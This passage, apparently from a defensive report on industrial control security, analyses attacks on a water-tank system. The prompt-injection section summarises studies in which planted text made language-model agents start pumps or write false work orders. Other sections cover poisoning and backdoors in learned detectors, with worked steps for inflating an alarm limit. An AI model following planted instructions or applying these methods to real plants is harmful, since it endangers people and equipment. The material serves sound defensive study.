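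The attack uses two learned agents. A scheduler decides how long to wait and how long the delay should last, and a disturber picks which messages to delay. The agents are rewarded for disrupting the process and avoiding detection. The pair took 450 training episodes to settle on a strategy, while a single agent that made both decisions took about 1,200.

The researchers trained the agents in simulation and tested them on a physical testbed, where a Siemens PLC mixed liquids from two reservoirs in a third tank. The defences were a commercial firewall with intrusion prevention and five neural-network detectors. In every test the attacker already controlled the PLC, its remote input and output equipment, or the link between them, but the attacker's knowledge of the detectors varied. With no knowledge, the attacker did not know the detectors' design or the data they used. With partial knowledge,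 the attacker knew the types of detector and had normal records from a related process. With full knowledge, the attacker had the detectors' parameters and alarm thresholds.

The table gives each detector's recall, first against random delays and then against the stealthier of two learned strategies, "low and slow".

| Detector | Random delays | Low and slow, no knowledge | Low and slow, partial knowledge | Low and slow, full knowledge |
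|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.0006 |
| CNN | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.0005 |
| ResNet | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.0010 |
| LSTM | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.0010 |
| Transformer | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.0009 |

Against an attacker with no knowledge, recall was 0.70, but only about 51% of the alarms were genuine. If half of the test data contained attacks, a detector that raised alarms at random 70% of the time would have scored about the same.

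Adversarial training helped most against the attacker with partial knowledge, raising recall to between 0.43 and 0.50. Recall reached only 0.05 to 0.07 against the attacker with full knowledge. The best combination of defences tested had an average recall of 0.52.

The physical effects were modest, though still costly for a plant that mixes medicines. The low-and-slow strategy made the process miss its set points by about 3%, and a more aggressive strategy made it miss them by about 9%. With the settings used in the main experiments, the stealthy attack increased the number of actuator cycles by 7.9% and cut throughput by 4.1%.

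The results also depend on the speed of the process. The study limits each stealthy delay to 150 milliseconds. If the order to stop the tank's pump arrived that late, only about 1.3 extra litres would enter even at full rate, raising the level by roughly a hundredth of a centimetre. Motion control and safety systems are sensitive to such delays, but Pasikhani and colleagues expect the attack to be easier to notice there. They also left out detectors based on physical laws and on side channels, such as a PLC's magnetic emissions. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on neural-network detectors alone, but it does not show how well the attack would work against a simple limit on how late a valve may respond.

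### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language-model agent is a language model that can call functions, known as tools, to read data or take actions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker gets the model to treat their text as instructions. The injection is indirect if the text arrives in material the agent reads for its job, such as an email, a log entry or a maintenance record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces the weakness to the design of these systems, which put instructions and data into the same context (the text that the model processes). A PLC can treat a level reading only as a number, but a language model has no equally firm boundary between a technician's note and an order.

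Security specialists call the broader problem the confused deputy, a name Norm Hardy gave it in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler with permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file. Indirect injection has the same structure, since the planted text comes from someone with no authority to direct the agent (*Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, 2026).

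The tank's learned controller is also a confused deputy when a false level reading makes it run the pump. But an attacker who misleads the controller can only change the pump setting, because that is all the controller returns, whereas an attacker who redirects an agent can use every tool the agent has. ATLAS has an entry for prompt injection, but the agent's order to the pump would be as hard to classify in ATT&CK for ICS as an order from a misled controller.

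### Agents that already write to industrial equipment

Researchers have connected language models to real machines and let them change settings. Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, gave a model three tools to read, write and adjust the variables in a Siemens PLC. Five models each attempted 50 plain-language commands, with accuracies from 90% to 98%. The most common error was a missing minus sign, so that a request to reduce a motor's speed by 10 increased it by 10. The team then moved the system to a deployed spray-coating machine, where an operator could start the process by voice. The model's instructions include the credentials for connecting to the machines, which is convenient but puts secrets in the same context as whatever else the model reads.

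In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change set points on a real air-handling plant that dries air for a test chamber. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target range in 12 of 14 live runs. Every command had to pass through a fixed safety layer, which checked that the variable was on an approved list, that the value was in range and that no person had recently written to the plant. The layer also limited the size and frequency of changes and recorded every command, whether accepted or refused.

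*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, went further by having agents run a simulated factory of six modules around a conveyor belt, calling the machines' functions directly. The best two arrangements of agents completed 93% of the runs. Software offered the agents only the actions physically possible at that moment. This prevents many mistakes, but it would not stop an agent from overfilling a tank, which is physically possible.

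These studies show that agents can already write to industrial equipment, but they do not show how many commercial plants allow this. *From Detection to Action* (2026) argues that language models are not yet ready to handle faults in safety-critical process plants. One reason is that their actions seldom come with explicit checks against interlocks and operating limits. Another is that a plausible action can be unsafe if it comes too late.

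### What tests of injection have found

The demonstration closest to the planted text at the tank is *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, by a pseudonymous security researcher (veganmosfet, 2025). An assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had access to a mock SCADA system. When the user asked it to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions, it followed them and started a pump. The assistant would normally have asked for permission, but in the scenario the engineer had grown tired of the requests and chosen to accept them all.

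In a follow-up, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (veganmosfet, 2025), the planted text was in a web page, and the agent had no permission step. All six models tested, from a small one that ran on a laptop to OpenAI's GPT-5, could be made to start the mock pump, even though the tool's description warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. The larger models took more effort. The researcher rewrote the text until it worked and reported no success rates, so the experiments show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. The models are also at least a year old.

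Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) report the missing success rates in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, though for documents rather than commands. They planted text in the inputs to six industrial tasks, including turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders. Of 3,000 attempts on five models, 65.1% succeeded. The rate was 57.0% when the text was in a source document, as at the tank, and 73.2% when it was at the end of the prompt. Attempts succeeded 10.7% of the time on the most robust model, a version of Claude Sonnet, and more than 83% of the time on the three small open-weight models.

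Success depended heavily on the kind of text. Telling a model to ignore its instructions worked in 47.7% of attempts overall, but never on Claude Sonnet. Telling it that a fact in the document was wrong and supplying a false replacement worked in 45% of attempts on Claude Sonnet, and in 97% on the maintenance task across all models. At the tank, a false note that the level sensor reads 40 cm too high might therefore be more dangerous than an order to run the pump. Filters that look for suspicious instructions could easily miss the note, because maintenance records are meant to contain such corrections. The documents were synthetic, and Watson and colleagues did not test whether a false work order would lead to a wrong action in a plant.

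*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured the physical consequences of attacks on a simulated nuclear plant. Five language-model agents acted as the control room operators, while an attacker sent messages posing as, for example, a manager or equipment vendor. An attack could last up to ten messages and succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions. Fixed software classified the operators' actions by risk, and the riskier ones needed approval from a simulated human console. Even so, between 8.7% and 12.1% of the 149 attack sessions succeeded, depending on the model.

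A third of the sessions defeated at least one of the four models tested, but none defeated all four. Requiring two different models to agree before a command goes out might therefore help, though the sessions replayed attacks prepared in advance, and a real attacker could adapt to both models. The same set of added safeguards could lower the attack success rate against one model and raise it against another.

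Since no model has resisted every attack, the agent's permissions matter more than its instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says the decisive backstop is the authority the agent still has after an attacker has redirected the model. veganmosfet recommends removing the agent's write tools and disabling writes in the SCADA system. That is sensible for an agent that only summarises maintenance records, but it would rule out the uses that Hofmann, Joo and their colleagues are developing. For those, a layer like Joo and Kim's is a reasonable compromise. At the tank, it could refuse any set point above 3.0 m and any second start within ten minutes, whatever the agent had read. It would still accept a harmful command within those limits, and a limit that depended on the reported level would fail if that level were false.

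## Attacks on training data: altered records and retraining

A false level reading or a forged command can overfill the tank the same day. Altered historian records do no harm until engineers train a new controller or detector on them, which may be weeks later, but the attacker never has to send anything to the pump.

### From the sensor to the deployed model

A record passes through several hands before a model learns from it. The table follows a reading of 2.93 m at the tank.

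| Step | What happens to the reading | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The sensor measures 2.93 m | Maintenance staff who calibrate it; anyone who can reach it |
| Control network | The PLC passes the value on | Anyone with a place on the network |
| Historian | The database stores the value and the time | Database administrators; engineers who correct bad data; the collection software |
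| Export and cleaning | A script fills gaps, drops faulty values and lines up level with flow | Whoever maintains the script or holds the exported file |
| Labelling | Someone marks the period as normal or abnormal | Operators and engineers; an outside labelling company |
| Training | An algorithm fits the model to the records | Data scientists; suppliers of training software |
| Deployment | An engineer copies the model file to the PLC | Control engineers; the vendor |

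Errors or manipulation at any stage can contaminate the final training data, as Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. This can happen without an attacker. At the tank, a cleaning script that discards unusually high levels as sensor faults would remove the few records of levels above 3.0 m, which are the records the controller needs most.

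Labelling is a weak point for detectors that learn only from normal operation. Engineers don't have time to inspect every minute of a year's records, so they may treat any period without an alarm as normal. The detector's own alarms then determine its next training data. If the detector misses an attacker's false readings, they enter that data labelled "normal".

Attackers also differ in what they can do to the records. An attacker with write access to the historian can change old readings, while one who controls only the level sensor can only add new ones. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, call this more limited access an "append" permission.

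### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Poisoning is indiscriminate if the attacker wants the model to work badly in general. Someone could scatter random errors through the tank's level records, and the retrained controller would choose poor pump settings at every level. Engineers would probably notice when they tested the controller, but they would still have to find and repair the records. MITRE's ATLAS has an entry, *Erode Dataset Integrity*, for attackers who want to reduce trust in the data and make people waste time correcting it.

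In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a wrong output only in chosen situations. At the tank, the attacker might edit only the records of quiet nights, so that the pump seems to run until 3.6 m. A test of the controller's average error could easily miss this, because quiet nights make up a small part of the records.

A backdoor also needs a trigger. Suppose the altered records show the pump running at 3.3 m whenever the inflow reading has just fluctuated in a particular pattern. The retrained controller would behave normally until someone reproduced that pattern, so tests on records without it would not reveal the backdoor.

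Training records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. If the tank's outflow meter wears and reads low, the residual will be slightly off every minute, and a retrained detector will treat the error as normal. Retraining is meant to follow such drift, but a patient attacker can imitate it, so drift and tampering are hard to tell apart in operation. Ozbek and colleagues add clerical causes, such as missing labels, attack periods marked with the wrong start time and careless merging of exported files.

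### Altered model files and suppliers

An attacker with access to the model file can change the model's parameters directly, without altering the records. The MITRE ATLAS entry *Poison AI Model* covers this, but it also covers training a model on poisoned data, so Kiribuchi and colleagues match it to both model poisoning and data poisoning in their comparison with ATLAS. If an analyst writes only the ATLAS name in a threat model, readers can't tell whether to inspect the file or the records. Restoring a clean copy of the file undoes a direct change, but if the records are false, the next retraining will produce another bad model.

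Altered training data may also come from a supplier. MITRE's *Data*, the ATLAS entry on compromised data supplies, mentions public datasets and outside companies that label private ones. Suppose the water utility buys a detector that a vendor trained on several customers' records. A digital signature would show that the file is the one the vendor released, but not that the training records were sound. A model file can also carry malicious code that runs on the computer that opens it. This is an ordinary intrusion and would succeed even if nobody used the model.

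MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes false data getting in through the supply chain or after an attacker has gained access to the system. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, lists all four of these ATLAS entries but doesn't yet link any of them to a digital artefact, so an analyst can't follow such links to defences against poisoning.

### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

Evasion targets a finished model, but an attacker who poisons one chooses data knowing that someone will then fit the model to them. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, write this as one optimisation inside another:

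choose P to minimise L(a, w\*)

where w\* is the w that minimises E(D ∪ P, w)

subject to g(P) ≤ τ and g(V) ≤ τ

In the second line, the engineers fit the parameters w to minimise the training error E on the existing data D and the poison P together. In the first line, the attacker seeks a small error L when the fitted detector is run on the planned attack a, since a large error would raise the alarm. To keep the poisoning from being noticed, the last line requires the alarm score g to stay within the threshold τ for the poison and also for V, a set of ordinary records, because a burst of false alarms would lead someone to inspect the detector.

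The attacker influences w\* only through P, so they must retrain the detector to test each candidate for P. In the experiments by Kravchik and colleagues, each round of the search took 28 to 84 seconds, even with a small detector.

### How the tank's alarm limit doubles in eight weeks

The same problem can be solved by hand for the tank. Suppose the detector is trained only by a program that resets its alarm limit every week to 1.1 times the largest residual it accepted as normal. In an ordinary week, the largest residual is about 1.82 cm and occurs when the pump starts, so the limit stays at 2 cm.

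An attacker who controls the level report wants the limit to be as high as possible. A residual above the limit would set off the alarm and drop out of the calculation, so the attacker keeps just below it, at 99%. Each week the limit is multiplied by

1.1 × 0.99 = 1.089

After k weeks it is 2 × 1.089ᵏ cm, which gives 2.18 cm after one week, 2.81 cm after four and about 3.96 cm after eight.

The attacker then freezes the reported level at 2.9 m while the tank fills. The size of the residual now equals the rate at which the water rises, so the limit is also the fastest rise that a frozen report can hide. The water takes about 45 minutes to climb the 90 cm to the float switch at just under 2 cm a minute, and about 23 minutes at just under 3.96 cm a minute. If the tank fills at 3 cm a minute, a frozen report would raise the alarm at once under the original limit but goes unnoticed after five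 weeks of poisoning. After 11 weeks the limit is above 5 cm, and the alarm does not go off even when the pump runs at its full rate.

The attacker needs just one false reading a week for this, because the program uses only the largest residual. That makes eight readings out of about 80,000, or 0.01%.

An attacker with write access to the historian might not need eight weeks. If the program trusted every stored record without an alarm, one altered record with a residual of 3.6 cm would raise the limit to 3.96 cm at the next reset.

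Poisoning defeats only the checks that someone refits to the poisoned records, so the other safeguards still work. A running total of the residuals, with its own limit fixed at 10 cm, would catch the frozen report within three minutes when the water rises at 3.9 cm a minute. The float switch is unaffected because it uses no training data.

### Why a detector's memory matters

The tank's limit grows quickly because each reset starts from the last one. Kloft and Laskov analysed a different rule, in which the detector stores the average of past records and raises an alarm when a new record is further than a distance r from that average. The attacker does best by supplying records exactly r from the average, in the direction of the planned attack, so that the average moves towards the attack.

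The number of poisoned records an attacker needs depends on how many records the detector averages. If it always averages n records, each poisoned one moves the average by r/n, so moving it by D times r takes about nD records. If it averages every record it has received, each new record has less weight than the one before, and the attacker needs roughly n(eᴰ − 1), where n is now the number of records at the start. With n = 1,000 and D = 5, the attacker needs 5,000 records in the first case and about 147,000 in the second, provided that all the new records are the attacker's.

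A long memory therefore protects the detector, but it also slows the detector's adjustment to legitimate changes in the plant. It would not help at the tank, where the program takes a maximum instead of an average, so one large residual would keep the limit high for as long as the record stayed in use. With a memory of one week, the limit drops back to 2 cm at the first reset after a week without false readings.

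Kloft and Laskov also proved that an attacker who supplies a small enough share of the new data can move the average only a limited distance, however long the attack lasts. The assumption of a small share would fail at the tank, because all the level readings come from one sensor.

### Poisoning experiments on industrial detectors

Kravchik and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to poison neural-network attack detectors that retrain on a plant's operating data. Their detector, an autoencoder, learned only from readings that had raised no alarm. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector but controlled only one sensor. Its false readings went to both the controller and the detector, which made the attacker's task harder than in most evasion experiments, where only the detector receives them.

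The researchers chose seven attacks from the SWaT testbed in which a false level reading would overfill a tank or drain it. For each one, they tried to make the retrained detector accept the attack. They compared two ways of choosing the poisoned readings. One works backwards through the training steps to calculate how changing the false readings would change the fitted model. The other is much cruder and moves the readings from normal towards the planned attack in the largest steps the detector tolerates.

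The crude method succeeded in 25 of 28 tests, and the mathematical method in 20. The tests combined the seven attacks with four settings for how many readings the detector examined at a time. When the detector examined only two readings at a time, the crude method needed between one and 11 stretches of false data. With longer sequences it needed up to 39, and it failed three times on an attack that lowered the reported level by a millimetre a second.

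On artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoned data as there had been training data. Kravchik and colleagues infer that the detectors have some inherent robustness, because an attack that takes so long may be noticed, or ordinary changes in the process may spoil it. Two of them, Kravchik and Shabtai, had reached a similar view in *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020). Simple changes to the detector also helped. For one large attack on the artificial signals, eight stretches of poisoned data defeated a detector that examined two readings at a time, and five defeated one that examined 22, but it took 62 to defeat the two running together.

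If a plant avoids this problem by never retraining its detector, the detector may stop working. Kravchik and colleagues cite two datasets, recorded at different times on the same testbed, that differed so much that a detector trained on the older one was useless on the newer.

The SWaT tests were seriously limited because they altered recorded data, so no tank responded to the false readings. The follow-up, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), used a simulated chemical plant whose controllers reacted to the poisoned data. This made the attack much harder to prepare, because the reactions showed up in other signals, where the detector could flag them, and the poisoned data could shut the plant down before the real attack began. The researchers had to train two more models, one to predict the reactions and one to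 predict shutdowns.

With that help, 4 to 11 stretches of poisoned data were enough to hide each of four attacks, although in one case the detector still raised alarms just before the plant shut down. But the attacker's knowledge was essential. When the defender used a convolutional network, poison prepared for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests, which used artificial signals. It lowered the convolutional network's residuals, but not enough to hide the attack.

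### Eleven detectors with 1% to 10% contamination

Ozbek and colleagues tested a simpler threat in August 2026. They mixed recorded attacks, rather than specially calculated poison, into the normal training data. This could happen by accident if someone forgot to remove an incident from an export. They trained 11 kinds of detector on SWaT records, with contamination equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean normal data. In one version they picked the attack records at random, in another they picked those closest to the average normal record, and in a third they added small random errors to normal records instead of adding attack records.

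The table gives each detector's F1 score with clean training data, and its lowest score under any of the 12 combinations.

| Detector | What it compares a record with | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of a 30-step sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded the neighbouring records are | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby records | 0.87 | 0.20 |
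| Autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of a single record | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest record | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | A boundary around the normal records | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | A linear summary of all normal records | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | How common each sensor's value is | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | The nearest large cluster | 0.75 | 0.57 |
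| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate it | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | The centre of the data, without extremes | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The detectors that scored best on clean data were often the most fragile. With 1% randomly chosen attack records in the training data, the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.85 to about 0.34 and the LSTM autoencoder from 0.88 to about 0.44. PCA, which trains in 1.5 seconds, barely changed. A few attack records among a record's closest neighbours easily mislead the nearest-neighbour detector, but they hardly affect PCA because it summarises the whole dataset.

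The design of the test may explain part of the collapse. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, the study split the records at random, so records from neighbouring moments of the same attack could end up in both the contaminated training data and the test data. A nearest-neighbour detector would then match a test record to an almost identical one that it had learned to treat as normal. The test is realistic for a plant that suffers the same attack twice, but it probably overstates the danger from a new attack.

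The study may be too optimistic in another respect, because it set every alarm threshold with clean, labelled records that included attacks. Many plants have no such records, and a fault in the historian could also contaminate any that exist. The small random errors in normal records had little effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tried only one size of error and did not test errors that all went in the same direction, as the attacker's do at the tank.

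### A backdoor in traffic classifiers

Some detectors learn from network traffic instead of process readings. In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) planted backdoors in neural networks that classify traffic as normal or malicious. One of their datasets came from an industrial setup where a PLC controlled an electric motor standing in for a liquid pump. The other contained more than seven million packets from nine internet-connected devices.

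The attacker in this study controls only one device and contributes its normal traffic, correctly labelled, to the training data. They know which statistics the model uses, but cannot change the labels, the malicious samples or the software that computes those statistics from packets. The trigger is a burst of extra packets, added to the device's normal traffic, that shifts the statistics. After training, the attacker adds the same burst to malicious traffic, and the model classifies it as normal.

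When 2% of the training data came from the altered traffic, the model misclassified 98% of triggered samples of one flooding attack on the industrial network and 78% of samples in which the attacker intercepted messages. The lowest rate was 39%, for Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices. Without the trigger, the models still recognised attacks accurately. A standard method for finding backdoors, which looks for two separate clusters in a neural network's internal activity, did not separate the triggered samples from the normal ones.

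Chathoth and Lee compare these figures with an attack that relabels malicious samples as normal, which required changing between 15% and 80% of the labels. The comparison makes the backdoor look somewhat better than it is, because relabelling counted as a success only if it worked every time, and because the backdoor attacker must still be able to add the trigger to the malicious traffic later, which relabelling does not require.

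### Why the percentages are not comparable

The 1% that ruined a nearest-neighbour detector and the 2% that planted a backdoor are percentages of different things, so they are not evidence that the first model is twice as easy to poison.

| Source | What the figure counts | What the attacker does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozbek and colleagues | Attack records added, as a percentage of the clean normal records | Gets attacks into the normal data | A lower F1 score across the test |
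| Chathoth and Lee | Share of all training data, normal and malicious, taken from the altered traffic | Supplies correctly labelled normal traffic | The model misclassifies attacks that carry the trigger |
| Kravchik and colleagues | Number of stretches of false data, sometimes exceeding the original data | Sends false readings that raise no alarm | One planned attack goes undetected |
| The tank | False readings among all readings in eight weeks | Sends false readings that raise no alarm | A higher alarm limit |

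The papers also calculate the share of altered data differently. Ozbek and colleagues give the number of altered records they add as a percentage of the clean ones, so their 10% is 9.1% of the final training data. Chathoth and Lee count everything from the altered traffic as altered, although their program selected only a fifth of the original packets in it for a trigger.

The figures also don't show how much an attacker would have to do. In the SWaT comparison, 1% is roughly 2,800 records, or about 46 minutes of an attack in progress that someone must pass off as normal operation. Anyone with write access to the historian could do that in an afternoon. An attacker who controls only the level sensor could not get those records past a working detector, but could still double the tank's alarm limit with 0.01% of the data. A threat model is therefore more useful if it records which step on the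 path from sensor to model the attacker can change, rather than a percentage.

### Whether an altered historian is a form of persistence

An analyst who finds false records in the historian can reasonably call them an attack on data or, in the terms of MITRE ATLAS, Persistence. MITRE defines Persistence as keeping a foothold through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions, and gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as examples of what attackers leave behind.

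Altering training records is an attack on data, and it is also persistence if it lets the intruder keep some control over the plant. Suppose the utility finds the intruder, changes every password and reinstalls every computer, but keeps the historian's records and trains the next controller on them. If the intruder had scattered random errors through the records, the next controller would be worse, but the intruder could do nothing further, so this would be only an attack on data. If the records contained a backdoor, the next controller would learn it, and anyone who could make the inflow reading flicker could still start the pump. This would also be persistence, because the intruder would not need an account on any computer to do that.

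Targeted poisoning has a lasting effect and can also give the intruder a foothold. The controller that overfills the tank on quiet nights will do so whether or not the intruder comes back. The poisoning becomes a foothold only if the intruder can bring about the conditions that trigger it, for instance by closing a valve downstream so that demand looks low.

How long an attack's effects last depends on how the model is retrained. The raised alarm limit disappears soon after the attacker stops, because the program uses only the past week's data. An altered model file lasts until engineers train a new model from scratch, but its effects may survive if they instead adjust the old parameters, as Kravchik and colleagues did in their experiments. False records in the historian can remain after every model trained on them has been replaced, and restoring a clean model from a backup removes their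 effect only until the next retraining. A threat model should therefore note how far back the data used in each retraining goes.

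## Where the three kinds of attack meet

An intruder at the tank could falsify readings, send bad commands or alter training records. An analyst who assesses these attacks one at a time can easily miss that a single device gives access to all three, so it helps to go through the system component by component.

The tank example needs two more components, a sensor gateway and a model server. The gateway collects readings from the level sensor and the flow meters and passes them to the controller, the detector and the historian. It also relays the controller's commands to the pump. The model server trains the learned controller on the historian's records and stores the trained model.

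### What an attacker can do at each component

Each cell of the table gives the access an attacker needs, the effect and the closest catalogue entry. "ICS" stands for ATT&CK for ICS.

| Component | Telemetry | Commands | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor gateway | Control of the gateway. The controller and the detector read a false level. ICS: Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message | Control of the gateway. The pump receives altered orders. ICS: Adversary-in-the-Middle | Control of the gateway. The historian stores the false level. ATLAS: Poison Training Data |
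| Historian | Permission to change records. Operators see false trends. ICS: Manipulation of View, for the effect only | Permission to read records. The attacker learns when a bad command would do most harm, but cannot send one. ICS: Monitor Process State | Permission to change records. The next model learns from false levels. ATLAS: Poison Training Data |
| Engineering workstation | An engineer's account. A changed sensor setting makes the level read low. ICS: Modify Parameter | An engineer's account. A new PLC program runs the pump too long. ICS: Program Download | An engineer's account. The attacker edits exported records. ATLAS: Poison Training Data |
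| Model server | Permission to read the model. The attacker works out which false level restarts the pump. ATLAS: Craft Adversarial Data | Permission to change the model. The PLC receives a model that runs the pump too long. ATLAS: Poison AI Model | Control of the training program. The program drops or alters chosen records. ATLAS: Poison Training Data |
| Controller | Control of the PLC. The model reads a false level from the PLC's memory. ICS: Manipulate I/O Image | Control of the PLC. A changed program runs the pump too long. ICS: Modify Program | Control of the PLC. The historian stores false levels that the PLC reports. ATLAS: Poison Training Data |
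| Operator display | Control of the display computer. Operators see a false level. ICS: Manipulation of View | An operator's account. The attacker starts the pump. ICS: Unauthorized Message: Command Message | An operator's account. The attacker marks an attack as normal operation. ATLAS: Poison Training Data |

Only one cell contains no direct attack, because the historian sends no orders to the pump. Its records can still help an attacker time an order sent from elsewhere. Ten of the 18 entries come from ATT&CK for ICS and eight from ATLAS. An analyst using only ATT&CK for ICS would find no close match for the training-data column or the model server, and one using only ATLAS would find no close match for the other ten cells.

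An attacker with access to the gateway, the workstation or the controller can use that same access for all three kinds of attack. The gateway deserves the most attention because the controller and the detector both depend on it. *Industrial Protocol Gateways Under Analysis* (Balduzzi, 2020) describes flaws in devices that translate between industrial protocols. An attacker could use these flaws to block or manipulate both the operators' view of the process and their control over it.

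The workstation, by contrast, is dangerous because it connects networks. According to MITRE's *Workstation* (2023), engineers may use these computers to move files between control devices and other networks. Some are laptops that engineers carry between networks that are otherwise unconnected.

MITRE's lists of techniques for each asset don't fully reflect these overlaps. MITRE's *Data Gateway* (2023) describes a device that forwards both control and monitoring data, but under Unauthorized Message it links the device only to false reports. An analyst would have to find false commands under Adversary-in-the-Middle. MITRE's *Data Historian* (2023) includes destroying data but has no technique specifically for altering stored records, even though one of the detection rules MITRE suggests for false reports checks for historian entries that override values from devices. The catalogue has no asset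 called a model server. The nearest is the application server, which, according to MITRE's *Assets*, can handle data analysis and alarm management. If a plant trained its controller and ran its detector on one such server, the two would share another component.

### Shared access, enabling and hiding

Two attacks can be related in three ways. To tell which applies, an analyst can imagine that one attack never happened and ask how that would affect the other.

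Two attacks have shared access if they start from the same foothold but blocking one leaves the other working just as well. An intruder in the gateway could forge a command to the pump today and feed false level readings to the historian for months. Blocking the forged command would not stop the false readings. The attacker in the Maroochy breach had shared access, since one radio system carried both the false data and the false instructions.

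One attack enables another if the second would be impossible without the first. This link is a join in the shared model of the plant. For example, an attacker who breaks into the historian can then alter the training data.

An attack on one component can also enable an attack on another. MITRE's *Project File Infection* (2026) covers malicious changes to the files engineers use to program a PLC, a method that Stuxnet used. MITRE lists only the workstation as the target, but an engineer who loads the infected file onto the controller spreads the attack to it. An altered model file would spread from the model server to the PLC in much the same way.

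If the second attack would still work without the first but someone would notice it sooner, the first attack hides the second. False reports can hide an attack by making the process look normal or by drawing staff to an invented fault elsewhere.

Hiding an attack helps the intruder more when the damage takes longer, and adds nothing when the damage takes only seconds. Suppose an intruder in the gateway runs the pump at its full rate when the tank is at 3.0 m and nobody is drawing water. If the readings are true, and operators take ten minutes to notice and switch the pump off by hand, the water reaches 3.5 m, which is too high. If the intruder instead reported a steady level and no inflow, the residual would be zero, and the pump would run for 16 minutes until the float switch stopped it at 3.8 m. If the switch were also broken, the tank would overflow.

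Two attacks can be related in more than one of these ways. The attacker who uses poisoning to slowly raise the tank's alarm limit does so to hide a false level report weeks later, and uses the same access to the level readings for both attacks.

### How one intrusion defeats two safeguards

Shared access also changes the arithmetic of risk. Suppose one team estimates a probability of 0.1 that an attacker will deceive the controller in a given year, and another team estimates a probability of 0.1 that an attacker will blind the detector. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is

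0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Now suppose that the attacker would do both through the gateway. If the probability of a gateway intrusion is 0.1, and an intruder achieves both aims 80% of the time, the probability is

0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

This is eight times as high. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real plant.

Neither team need have made a mistake. The error comes from multiplying their results as if blinding the detector were no more likely after the controller had been deceived. The correct formula is

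P(both) = P(controller deceived) × P(detector blinded, given that the controller is deceived)

With independence, the last term is 0.1. If every deception comes through the gateway and every gateway intrusion deceives the controller, it is 0.8.

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is a single event that disables several safeguards, such as a flood that stops both a pump and its backup. Similarly, a common-cause compromise is a single intrusion that defeats several safeguards the analyst had counted as independent.

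The next table varies the numbers. The second column applies when deceiving the controller and blinding the detector each have the probability in the first column.

| Probability of gateway intrusion | Both, if independent | Both, if an intruder achieves both 20% of the time | 50% of the time | 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
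| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

Assuming independence is harmless when intrusions are common and seldom achieve both aims. For example, if the probability of an intrusion is 0.2 and 20% of intrusions achieve both aims, both methods give 0.04. A team with a well-protected gateway may underestimate its remaining risk by the largest factor, though the risk itself is small. If the probability of an intrusion is only 0.01 and 80% of intrusions achieve both aims, the true probability is 80 times the estimate that assumes independence.

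Adding safeguards helps only if they don't share the same weakness. Suppose the utility buys a second detector that reads the same gateway. If the same false readings get past both detectors, the probability is still 0.08, not the 0.001 an analyst would get by assuming independence and multiplying by another 0.1. The float switch doesn't share this weakness because it receives nothing from the gateway. If it fails 1% of the times it is needed, the probability that the attacker deceives the controller, blinds the detector and the switch also fails is 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008. Multiplying is reasonable here unless the attacker is an employee who can also reach the float.

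The utility could also give the detector its own gateway. If intrusions into the two gateways were independent, the probability of both would fall to 0.01, but the probability of at least one would rise from 0.1 to 0.19. The utility would have more incidents but fewer serious ones. Intrusions would probably not be independent if the gateways were identical and had the same password.

### The Idaho and Georgia Tech assessment of nuclear plants

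Researchers at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology have studied a much more complicated system. Designers of advanced reactors want control systems that need fewer staff, and some propose building them from learned models.

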